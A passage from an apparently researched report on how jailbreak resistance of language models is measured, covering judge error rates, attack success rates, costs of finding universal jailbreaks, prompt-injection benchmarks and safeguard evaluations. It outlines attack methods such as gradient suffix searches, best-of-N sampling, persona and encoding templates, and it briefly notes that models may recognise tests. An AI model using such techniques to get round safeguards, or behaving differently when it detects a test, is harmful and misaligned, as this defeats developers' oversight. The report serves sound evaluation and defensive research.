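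False alarms also accumulate over many attempts. Suppose 0.1% of attempts produce a harmful response and another 1% produce a harmless one that the judge flags. A program that stops at the first flagged response will stop at a harmless one about ten times out of eleven. More attempts don't improve those odds. If the program also uses the judge's score to decide which inputs to refine, it may learn to produce text that the judge wrongly flags, which raises the rate of false alarms.

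### Judges against human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested judges on such responses against 6,642 human labels. The researchers used 100 HarmBench requests to attack four open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters in five ways: repeated plain requests, a gradient search, a gradient search guided by a judge, best-of-N with up to 10,000 attempts per request, and rewriting by another model. People rated each response from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the information was wrong.

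The researchers then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. For the main comparison they selected 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the average accuracy as 57% in the text and 53% in a figure caption. Accuracy varied with three things.

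| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The attack | On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one 64% of the time for the plain gradient search, but 48% for the judge-guided one |
| The attacked model | On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was 45% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model |
| The subject of the request | Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge |

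Changing the threshold for flagging a response didn't solve the problem. Combining judges didn't either, because they often made the same mistakes. On some requests, almost all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

The "coin flip" applies to responses that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT's classifier, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers kept only these to save labelling time. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of the 6,642 as harmful, or 22%, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. The classifier had therefore wrongly flagged all the harmless responses in the sample, and the sample left out most plain refusals. A judge that correctly rated 900 plain refusals as harmless but was right about only half of 100 doubtful responses would be 95% accurate overall. The sample also left out harmful responses that the classifier had missed,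 so the study can't show how much harm automatic judges overlook in total.

Judges have done better in other tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two small collections of English responses. On the first, which includes refusals, HarmBench's classifier was 88.3% accurate and the best judge, JADES, was 92.3% accurate. JADES splits a request into parts and scores how well the response answers each. It reached 95.2% on the second collection, which has no refusals, so easy refusals can't fully explain why the results are better than those in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. But only 73 of the 330 responses in the second collection were successful jailbreaks, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been 78% accurate.

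The weakest judge on the second collection, from JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate. Its published scores imply that it flagged 85 responses as successful jailbreaks, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. Its verdicts would have given a success rate of 26%, when the true rate was 22%. The rates were close because many of the errors cancelled out, but more than a third of the recorded successes were false. On a safer model, there would have been fewer successes to miss, so false alarms would have made up an even larger share of the errors.

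### Comparisons that depend on the judge

Judge errors can change which attack or model looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved best-of-N from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction suits an attack that stops at its first flagged response, but it is too severe when a request has several flagged responses and only one has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. The correction doesn't undermine the best-of-N results of Hughes and colleagues, who checked flagged responses by hand.

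Changing the judge can affect the reported attack success rate (ASR) more than changing the attack. When Davis and colleagues changed the language model used as the judge but kept its instructions the same, the reported ASR of one gradient attack ranged from 6% to 88%. Their alternative method has a model reconstruct the request from the response alone, then tests whether this reconstruction matches the original request better than similar decoys do. This cut the range from 82 percentage points to 12. However, the method misses successful attacks when the response reveals too little about the request, so it tends to understate ASR.

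An automatic judge's errors may also differ from model to model. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on almost 5.3 million responses from 25 models. The gap between the attack success rates measured by the two judges varied by up to 24 points across models and up to 25 across attacks. They also re-examined OpenAI's published comparison of two 2024 models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 313 forbidden requests. By their reading of OpenAI's chart, the automatic judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's. If the two models were equally safe, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Human checks put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that would occur by chance about 38% of the time.

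If the judge missed no violations, these figures imply that its false-unsafe rate was about 5% for o1 and 12% for Claude. Most of o1's apparent safety advantage came from that difference.

Some flagged responses are also of little use to an attacker. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that developers of jailbreaks often greatly exaggerated their success, and that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable. Their scoring method gives a refusal zero and rates any other response from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

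score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8.

With the common threshold of 0.5, the two ratings must add up to more than 6, so a vague response doesn't count as a success.

### Errors before the judge sees a response

A badly run test would be inaccurate even with a perfect judge. Beyer and colleagues found that mishandling one invisible character lowered the success rate of a gradient attack on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, from 91% to 63%. Against Llama 3.1 8B, different but reasonable choices of prompt format, character filter and numerical precision produced success rates from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the model's standard system instructions lowered the rate to 47%. These tests used 100 requests each, so chance could explain the smallest differences but not the largest.

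Such mistakes can weaken the attack and so make a model look safer. Many studies also record only the response a model gives when it always picks the most likely next fragment of text, so they miss violating responses that appear only when the model picks with some randomness, as it does in ordinary use.

### Checking the judge's work

The most direct remedy for a judge's errors is for people to read the responses it counts as successes, as Nasr and colleagues did in their adaptive attacks on twelve safeguards. If people confirm that a response is harmful, it shows that the attack can work, whatever the judge's error rates. Measuring an average violation rate also requires checking unflagged responses, because reading only the flagged ones removes false alarms but doesn't reveal missed violations.

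Missed violations also weaken the evidence from a run that finds no violations. If a judge checks n independent responses and people find no real violations among those it flags, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the violation rate of about 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n, where s is the judge's sensitivity, the share of violations it catches. For 12,000 responses, a sensitivity of 80% raises the limit from 0.025% to 0.031%. To estimate sensitivity, people have to read some of the responses that the judge passed. If they read 1,000 and find no violations, the judge could still be missing violations in up to 0.3% of the responses it passes, three times the rate that AILuminate allows for its top grade.

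Beyer and colleagues recommend that people check about 100 examples for every new attack or safeguard. If half of the flagged responses are false alarms, 100 checks would estimate that share to within about 10 points, enough to expose a badly inflated ASR. Correcting a low benchmark score is much harder. Rearranging the formula for the measured rate gives

v = (m − f) / (s − f).

If a judge catches every unacceptable response and flags 1.1% of all responses, the estimated true rate of unacceptable responses is 0.1% if the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, and 0.3% if it wrongly flags 0.8%. A sample of 100 acceptable responses is too small to distinguish those two error rates. The judge's error rates must also be measured on responses to the same kind of attack, preferably from the same model, because they vary with both.

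When reading every flagged response would take too long, *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several for each request. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. But the judge may misread all ten responses to a request for the same reason, so someone should still read a few of them.

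## How can resistance to a determined attacker be measured?

A violation rate measures how often a model fails. A determined attacker keeps trying until something works, so a test of resistance to such an attacker has to measure how much effort it takes to make the model fail. Cryptographers call this effort the work factor of a system. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Risk Under Pressure* that tests of language models lack an equivalent. In their example, one model writes a defamatory article as soon as a user asks, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

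### Threat models and budget curves

A system's resistance depends on the attacker, so testers start with a threat model, which describes the attacker they assume. It covers the attacker's goal (such as one harmful answer or a method that works across a whole domain), knowledge of the safeguards, access (typed messages only, or the model's internals as well), and budget.

With the goal, knowledge and access fixed, let S(b) be the highest success rate the attacker can reach with budget b. This curve never falls as b grows, because an attacker can always leave part of the budget unspent. It also gives the cost of reaching any success rate τ:

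C(τ) = the smallest b for which S(b) ≥ τ.

The ranking of two models can change with the attacker's budget, as it can with the number of attempts. The model that ranks higher in a test with a $10 budget may offer far less protection than the other against anyone willing to spend $10,000.

A successful attack in testing gives an upper limit on C(τ), because testers can try only some of the possible attacks and someone else may know one that needs fewer resources.

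The attacker's goal also affects how the cost adds up. A universal jailbreak takes effort to find but then works on many requests. If finding it costs F, each request costs c, and a share s of the requests succeed, then n requests cost

(F + nc) / (ns)

per harmful answer. With F = $14,200, s = 75% and 1,000 requests, finding the jailbreak adds about $19 to the cost of each harmful answer. If the finder publishes it, F drops to zero for everyone else until the developer blocks the attack.

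### Measuring effort in computation

Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes, and a gradient search needs far more per attempt than a ready-made template. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, across the target model, the attacker's own model, any gradients and the judge. Running a model with N parameters on L fragments of text takes about 2NL operations. They then plot the share of successful attacks against the average total. One summary of this curve is the computation needed to succeed on half the requests.

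The tests covered ten open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and allowed at most ten queries per request. The table shows HarmBench results for four of these models, with computation in trillions of operations.

| Model | Templates: ASR | Templates: computation to reach 50% | Gradient search: ASR | Gradient search: computation to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 8.2 | 99% | 20.0 |
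| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 22.8 | 73% | 399.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 21.2 | 36% | Never reached |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 83% | 24.5 | 67% | 189.0 |

Attacking the larger Qwen2.5 model took 20 times as much effort with the gradient search, but less than three times as much with templates. An attacker with a choice would use templates, so the smaller increase is the relevant one. Extra safety training on Qwen3-4B slightly raised the effort needed for templates but nearly doubled the success rate of the gradient search. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this is because the training used attacks in natural language, whereas a gradient search produces strings unlike anything a person would write.

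None of these attacks takes enough computation to deter anyone. A gradient run on 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request. The totals also include the judge's share, and this 8-billion-parameter model accounts for nearly all the computation when templates target the smallest model. Attackers who read the answers themselves wouldn't need the judge, so the study is more useful for comparing attacks and models than for estimating how much computation an attack needs. It also included no attacks designed around a particular safeguard.

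### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, measures resistance by how many dollars an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. Its leaderboard, launched in July 2026, compares four closed models on this measure. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) define a universal jailbreak as a single attack that succeeds on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. They tested five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

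The attacker can only send requests through the provider's programming interface and uses 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. Each candidate attack combines a core strategy, which carries the harmful request, with optional additions such as a persona, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. More than 100 million combinations are possible. A program drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

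Trying all 1,500 candidates on all 360 harmful requests would have taken 540,000 trials per model, so the researchers screened them in stages. A candidate had to succeed on at least half of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24, and finally on at least three quarters of the full 72. A candidate with a true success rate of 75% has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage, so the screening itself should miss few universal jailbreaks.

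| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert candidates | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The $14,200 figure comes from FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Costs also vary by domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 at $24.

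These prices are for an attacker who combines techniques at random. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An attacker with the expert's knowledge would need to try one or two candidates on average to find one, instead of 16. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of domain and weaker model.

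The press release's subheading says that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol "did not fail once". The test supports a narrower claim, because an attack that worked on 70% of requests in every domain would not have counted. In Franco's tests, described earlier, a tree search succeeded on about 5% of harmful goals against Claude Fable 5. The two results don't conflict, because the tree search wrote a new prompt for each goal, whereas FAR.AI looked for one attack that worked on most goals.

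Errors by the automatic judge also affect the counts. In a sample of 600 responses, it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that people identified and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If those rates applied to every attack, a candidate with a true success rate v would have a measured rate of

0.764v + 0.023(1 − v).

An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests for its measured success rate to reach 75%. One that worked on 90% would measure as 69% and be left out. Hundreds of attacks passed, which suggests that the judge misses fewer of the answers that strong attacks produce, but Timm and colleagues agree that the true number of jailbreaks may be higher. They also argue that the judge's errors don't change the comparison between models. This is less certain for the two strongest models, because nearly all the successful jailbreaks available for checking the judge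 came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why "none found" gives only a lower limit

Suppose each random candidate has a probability u of being a universal jailbreak and costs c to test. If candidates are independent, the expected cost of finding the first one is

c / u.

With no successes among 1,000 candidates, the rule of three puts u at no more than about 0.3%, so the expected cost is at least about 333c. The true cost could be far higher, or infinite if no combination of these techniques works. Testing 10,000 candidates without a success would raise the lower bound to about 3,333c without any change to the model, so the bound depends partly on how many candidates the testers tried.

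By the counts alone, universal jailbreaks are at least 21 times as common among random candidates for Grok 4.5 as for the two strongest models, but the gap in dollars is about 245 to one. The mismatch between these ratios must come from the cost of testing each candidate or from details of FAR.AI's calculation, which also corrects for duplicate candidates. If most of the cost is the provider's fees, a model can look more secure in dollars simply because its provider charges more. Timm and colleagues report that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the ranking.

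The $14,200 limit applies only to this method of searching. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them for so many candidates and goals would have been too expensive. They add that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop improving. An attacker using an adaptive attack might succeed against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than $14,200, so the figure is not a lower limit on C(τ), the cost of an attack using the best available method.

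For this reason, FAR.AI describes its accompanying Minimal Standard for Safeguards as a floor. The standard requires models to resist known techniques that other developers already block, so a model that fails has a weakness its developer could have fixed with existing methods. Newer or adaptive attacks may still work on a model that passes. FAR.AI also kept some attacks out of the test, and its announcement says that a clean result "is not a certificate of safety".

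### How long experts need

Another way to measure resistance is to time how long skilled people take to break a system. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has worked with most of the leading developers on finding universal jailbreaks. Xander Davies, who works there, presented some of its results in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk he gave after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. He reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the testers still broke every system.

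Davies counts a jailbreak as universal only if it consistently produces harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges a harmful project requires. He attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards, not to more capable models. Scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097).

A jailbreak that takes a specialist seven hours could take a beginner weeks, or no time at all for someone who obtains the finished recipe. Reporting a single time per model also hides how much testers differ. When testers give up without success, the hours they spent are again only a lower limit on the time needed. If T hours of work produce no universal jailbreak and discoveries occur at a constant rate, the 95% upper limit on that rate is 3/T per hour. For example, 3,000 unsuccessful hours would imply an average of at least 1,000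 hours per discovery. A constant rate is doubtful, because testers learn as they go and hours spent by beginners may provide little evidence about experts.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that screen requests and answers. In 2025, Anthropic tested them with a synthetic set of prompts, a bounty programme that paid for successful attacks, and a public challenge. Business Standard reports that the filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%.

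As in the earlier example of twelve failures in 12,000, this average doesn't show whether the 440 successes were isolated or shared a technique an attacker could reuse. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, a bounty programme or public challenge lets people look for such a technique and refine it.

Timm and colleagues note that Anthropic deployed these filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and that OpenAI added several layers of protection to ChatGPT Agent two months later. They believe the strong results of both companies' models in 2026 came from more than a year of work on such layers.

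Bounties also depend on what happens after someone finds a jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI's head, Gleave, and others, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for attacks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But developers dispute how serious a finding is and decide when to fix it. A lack of reported jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of security, especially for a company that gives outsiders no clear way to report them.

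### Prompt injection within fifteen attacks

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in late 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one for prompt injection that allows several attacks. According to iAfrica, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models had slightly higher rates. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%.

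Each of these figures covers only one attack budget, meaning the number of attacks allowed per scenario. Suppose the 2.3% figure for Gemini 4 Argon is the share of test scenarios in which at least one of 15 independent attacks worked. After 150 attacks, the share could be anywhere from 2.3% to 21%, depending on how much the scenarios differ in difficulty. Publishing results for several budgets would narrow that range.

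A good result against prompt injection also doesn't imply resistance to jailbreaks. The tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Google's models were the best at resisting prompt injection, but FAR.AI found 249 universal jailbreaks for an older Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. This isn't a direct comparison because the models and tests differ. Still, a buyer worried about both threats needs test results for each.

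Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It has also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last on prompt injection.

### How serious is a particular jailbreak?

The risk from a jailbreak depends on how much it gives an attacker, as well as on how hard it is to find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3.

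| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to guide it | A novice can use it with little effort |
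| Ease of discovery | Takes a great deal of money, special access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical. Capability gain limits the effect of the other scores, so an easy jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't get a high rating.

Ease of discovery comes closest to the cost that FAR.AI measures. Capability gain depends on what else is available, including other companies' models. A jailbreak of a well-protected model can score 0 because a poorly protected model already offers the same help. This is reasonable for deciding which problems to fix first, since blocking the jailbreak would barely inconvenience an attacker who could switch models, but it means the rating doesn't measure how strong a safeguard is. The same jailbreak could also score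 differently two years later as other models and tools change.

Anthropic had already published an early draft of a similar framework when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. The Forum's version is also provisional. The Forum invited comments until December 21, 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advised against relying on the system in the meantime.

### Costs, skill and repeatability

Attack tests are harder to repeat than a fixed benchmark, which developers can rerun whenever they change a model. Even with screening, FAR.AI's first stage took 60,000 trials per model. Its expert results depend on one person's experience, and a different red-teamer might have found more or fewer jailbreaks. If developers hired their own testers, a model could appear secure because the testers were inexperienced.

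Outsiders also can't fully check the work, because FAR.AI withholds details of the successful attacks and gives the unredacted report only to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. Publishing everything would make the study easier to reproduce, but it would also give attackers working jailbreaks. Providers can also change their filters at any time, so an attack that fails when repeated may have worked until the provider blocked it.

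Results go out of date quickly. FAR.AI tested its four models in June and July 2026. When Gray Swan launched its tracker later that year, it covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. An update can make a model safer in one domain and weaker in others. Ten of the expert's candidates were universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none were on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had about as many or more in each of the other four domains.

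Testers also use different definitions and budgets, which makes their figures hard to combine. FAR.AI's dollars, the UK institute's hours and Gray Swan's 15 attacks have no common scale. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. Testers could make their results easier to compare by publishing the full threat model and success rates at several budgets, including for searches that found nothing.

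### Mathematical guarantees

Only a mathematical guarantee can rule out every attack of a given kind. Such guarantees exist for language models, but they cover very limited changes to a prompt.

Erase-and-check is an example. Suppose a filter recognises a harmful request in its original form, and an attacker adds up to 20 fragments of text at the end to hide it. The method runs the filter on the full prompt and on each version with 1 to 20 fragments removed from the end. One of these 21 versions must be the original request, which the filter recognises, so the method always detects the attack.

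The proof depends on the attacker adding text only at the end of the prompt. If the attacker could scatter 20 extra fragments through a prompt, bringing the total to 100, the filter would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions. The proof also doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter fails to recognise even without the added text, or one that the attacker has reworded. Checking more versions makes the filter more likely to block a harmless prompt by mistake.

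Checking a model's answers for known secrets, as in the experiment described earlier, gives a similarly narrow guarantee. It can ensure that a password never appears verbatim, but not that the model never reveals it in encoded form or one letter at a time.

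## What may and may not be claimed from a benchmark score?

People use benchmark scores to support claims ranging from a plain record of a test to a judgment that a system is safe to release. The score is only one premise in the argument for each claim. The table lists five claims, from least to most evidence needed, about a system that gave k violating responses to n prompts from D.

| Claim | What the benchmark supplies | What else the claim needs |
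|---|---|---|
| This version violated the rules on k of n prompts | The count | A record of the configuration and a check of the judge |
| It would do so at a similar rate on fresh prompts from D | An estimate of the rate | Independent prompts that the developer hasn't trained on |
| It is safer than another model for ordinary users | Scores for both models | Data on what users ask, how serious the failures are and what the models refuse needlessly |
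| It resists attackers with a stated budget | At most, proof that it doesn't | A search by adaptive attackers with that budget |
| It is safe to deploy | Evidence for a few of the premises | An argument about who will use it, what harm could follow and how much risk is acceptable |

A claim further down the table doesn't always imply the ones above it. A model could withstand skilled attackers who want help with weapons and still give harmful answers to people in distress.

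### The count and the rate

A benchmark score depends on details that reports often omit. Help Net Security reports that none of the public benchmarks and model cards Cisco's researchers reviewed showed how safety varies with a model's settings, such as the reasoning mode that made Grok 4.1 Fast much harder to attack. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the date of access, the exact model version, its settings, and the full instructions given to both the model and the judge.

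AILuminate assigns each violation to the category of the prompt, whatever the response contains. Ghosh and colleagues explain that if a prompt meant to elicit defamation instead gets a response that helps with fraud, the violation counts against the defamation score. A tester can therefore report k violations on defamation prompts, but cannot claim that the model gave k defamatory answers.

A confirmed violation proves that the system can fail in that way, however many later tests it passes. A high violation rate is also evidence that the system resists attackers poorly, because an attacker who can choose among the same prompts will succeed at least as often. A low rate is much weaker evidence that the system resists them well.

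A tester needs a large enough sample to claim a similar failure rate on new prompts. Anthropic's guidance for research on how AI affects its users, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, suggests at least 1,000 distinct items for simple single-turn tests and 100 for complex conversations. By the rule of three, tests of those sizes with no failures are still consistent with failure rates of up to 0.3% and 3%. A hundred conversations can reveal common failures but can't distinguish between two models that both fail rarely.

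The claim also covers only prompts in the benchmark's format. Anthropic warned in a November 2026 paper that results can change with seemingly minor choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended and how the options are ordered (reported by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

### Safer for ordinary users

The warning in Anthropic's paper applies to the company's own announcements. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests someone built. A passage Ryan quotes says that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it." In 2023, Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* made a similar point, describing many existing tests as limited indicators of capability or safety.

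An overall comparison can hide changes in both directions. In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports an overall rate of misaligned behaviour about as low as Claude Opus 4.5's, but also increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour. A buyer whose product is affected by one of those increases would learn little about it from the overall rate.

For a comparison to apply to ordinary users, it has to reflect what they ask. Yu and colleagues recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how common each kind of request is in real use. Let π be the share of conversations that contain a request in a given hazard category, and v the violation rate on those requests. Then

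expected violations per million conversations = 1,000,000 × Σ πv,

where the sum covers all categories. The two systems below are invented. One category of request appears in one of every 1,000 conversations and the other in one of every 100,000, but the benchmark gives them equal weight.

| System | Violation rate, common requests | Violation rate, rare requests | Benchmark score | Expected violations per million conversations |
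|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6% | 0.4% | 2% | 36 |
| B | 0.4% | 3.6% | 2% | 4.4 |

Systems A and B have the same score, but A would produce about eight times as many violations as B, close to the tenfold difference in Yu and colleagues' example. But if a violation on a rare request does 1,000 times as much harm as one on a common request, B's expected harm is nearly five times A's.

Yu and colleagues also use such a calculation to estimate that a medium-sized platform's annual liability would be on the order of $10,000. That figure depends on their assumptions about severity, and is more credible for harms common enough that someone has measured their cost than for unprecedented disasters.

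They also suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This bound will usually be too high for conversations in general, because most real messages are harmless. It makes more sense for conversations with people who are trying to cause harm, because they can use prompts at least as effective as the benchmark's.

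A low violation rate is also a poor guide to safety where refusing is itself a failure. Under AILuminate's rules on suicide and self-harm, a flat refusal passes. Anthropic argues in its paper that declining to engage with a user in crisis is a failure, because the user may need support and directions to human help. Ghosh and colleagues describe a possible remedy in which psychiatrists at a Stanford laboratory assess how strongly a prompt suggests suicidal thoughts and judge the answer accordingly. A later release may include this method.

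Some risks also become visible only over several messages. Business Standard gives an example from Anthropic's paper in which a user presents a romance scam, step by step, as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation shows an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic recommends having one model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. Anthropic fails the tested model if any reply is inappropriate.

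If a single failed reply fails the whole conversation, longer conversations are harder to pass even when the chance of failure per reply stays the same. With a 1% chance of failure per reply and five independent replies, 4.9% of conversations would fail. A failure rate per conversation therefore isn't comparable with a rate per prompt, and a fair comparison of two models requires conversations of similar length.

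If one model recognises tests more often than another, this may also account for part of the difference between their scores. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. More realistic tests should help, but Anthropic considers current ways of measuring the problem imperfect.

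### Where the average is the right quantity

A provider should try to reduce the expected rate of a harm that is frequent, limited in severity and adds up across users. Financial advice without a warning is an example. If the benchmark reflects what people ask, halving the rate of such answers on it would roughly halve their number across millions of conversations. This reasoning applies to counts of violations, but not to every safety score. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the scale relates to harm.

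The average is also a suitable measure for people who don't search for weaknesses, such as a teenager who asks a chatbot about self-harm or someone who makes a blunt request in anger. AILuminate's "naive" user represents both. A high violation rate on this user's prompts shows that real people will get violating responses without any skill or persistence.

Anthropic points out in its advice on testing AI agents that developers can run automated tests before a model has any real users. Running the same prompts on every new version is an easy way to catch regressions, or safeguards that no longer work. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes Cisco's proposed rule for such tests. A provider would hold back a new version for review if the attack success rate rose by more than three percentage points on the techniques or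 kinds of content where attacks succeed most often.

How often such a rule is triggered by chance depends on the number of prompts. If the true rate stays at 5% and the answers are independent, this would happen about one time in eight with 100 prompts per category, but only about once in a thousand with 1,000. A limit of three points is also too loose for the most serious hazards. A rise from 0% to 2% on requests for weapons could mean that a jailbreak had begun to work, but it would not trigger the rule.

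Buyers can use average scores to narrow their choices. A company with twenty candidate models could discard those that often fail on plain requests, then pay experts to attack the few that remain. It would risk discarding a model whose failures are frequent but trivial, so it should look at the categories of failure and some of the answers first.

The average violation rate is the wrong measure when one success could cause most of the harm. Few people want to build a biological weapon, but those who do can choose their inputs and keep trying. Lowering the violation rate on weapons prompts from 1% to 0.1% does little good if a determined person would succeed either way. The relevant measure is the chance that at least one such person succeeds, which depends on how much effort a success takes.

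Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which predates the current models, found that public benchmarks of biological knowledge soon become too easy for models and have uncertain implications for real risk. Epoch AI did not find strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but it considered the danger plausible and Anthropic's decision to adopt stricter precautions largely justified. When a catastrophe is possible, a developer may have good reason to add safeguards before any test has shown how large the risk is.

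### A single grade for yes-or-no decisions

Ghosh and colleagues want AILuminate's overall grade to help people without technical training answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?" and "Should I buy this system?" They also state, in the paper's list of limitations, that an expert who attacks a specific model with adaptive techniques "would achieve a substantially higher unsafe rate".

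These two positions are compatible only where expert attackers have little bearing on the decision. For example, a shop might run a customer-service chatbot on a small model that can't provide dangerous information beyond what a web search would turn up. Expert attackers would gain little from it, so the shop could reasonably give the benchmark score a lot of weight. But if a highly capable model is open to anyone, the expert attackers whom the benchmark leaves out may account for most of the risk.

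The grade is also more useful for rejecting a system than for approving one. A grade of "Poor" is a good reason to ask for an explanation before buying a system. A grade of "Very Good" only compares the system with the reference system, so it doesn't show whether the violation rate is low enough for a children's tutor or a medical service.

Ghosh and colleagues name other limits that matter for such decisions, none of which a reader would learn from the word "Good" alone on a product page. They wrote the rules in American English, followed US cultural norms, and held no public comment period. They ask readers to interpret results strictly as measurements for specific hazards and uses, and add that no evaluation can guarantee safety.

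Only 72 (34%) of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed come with an explicit statement of which risks they don't cover. Yu and colleagues included any benchmark intended to help prevent or reduce harm from AI, and coded each one for the risks it can detect, how it quantifies them and how it connects its measurements to the world.

Yu and colleagues classified risks by whether researchers are aware of them and whether they understand them. They found that 170 benchmarks (81%) test only for known risks, meaning understood problems with predetermined triggers, including fixed jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of known problems, for example by varying prompts automatically. Five deal with problems well documented in other research but rarely treated as safety issues, and two look for behaviour nobody had foreseen.

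Of the benchmarks, 166 (79%) rely on pass-or-fail rates, and 143 use only isolated, single-turn interactions. Nearly all of them (198) include a statement acknowledging some uncertainty, but it is usually a disclaimer with no calculation. For example, Yu and colleagues point out that AIR-Bench 2024 reports refusal rates without confidence intervals.

The review gives the same weight to a little-used test of bias as to a benchmark that every major developer runs, so its percentages describe the published literature better than they describe current practice. Developers also need tests of known risks with fixed prompts to catch regressions, so the finding is a problem mainly for anyone who presents such a test as a measure of general safety.

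### Resistance to attackers

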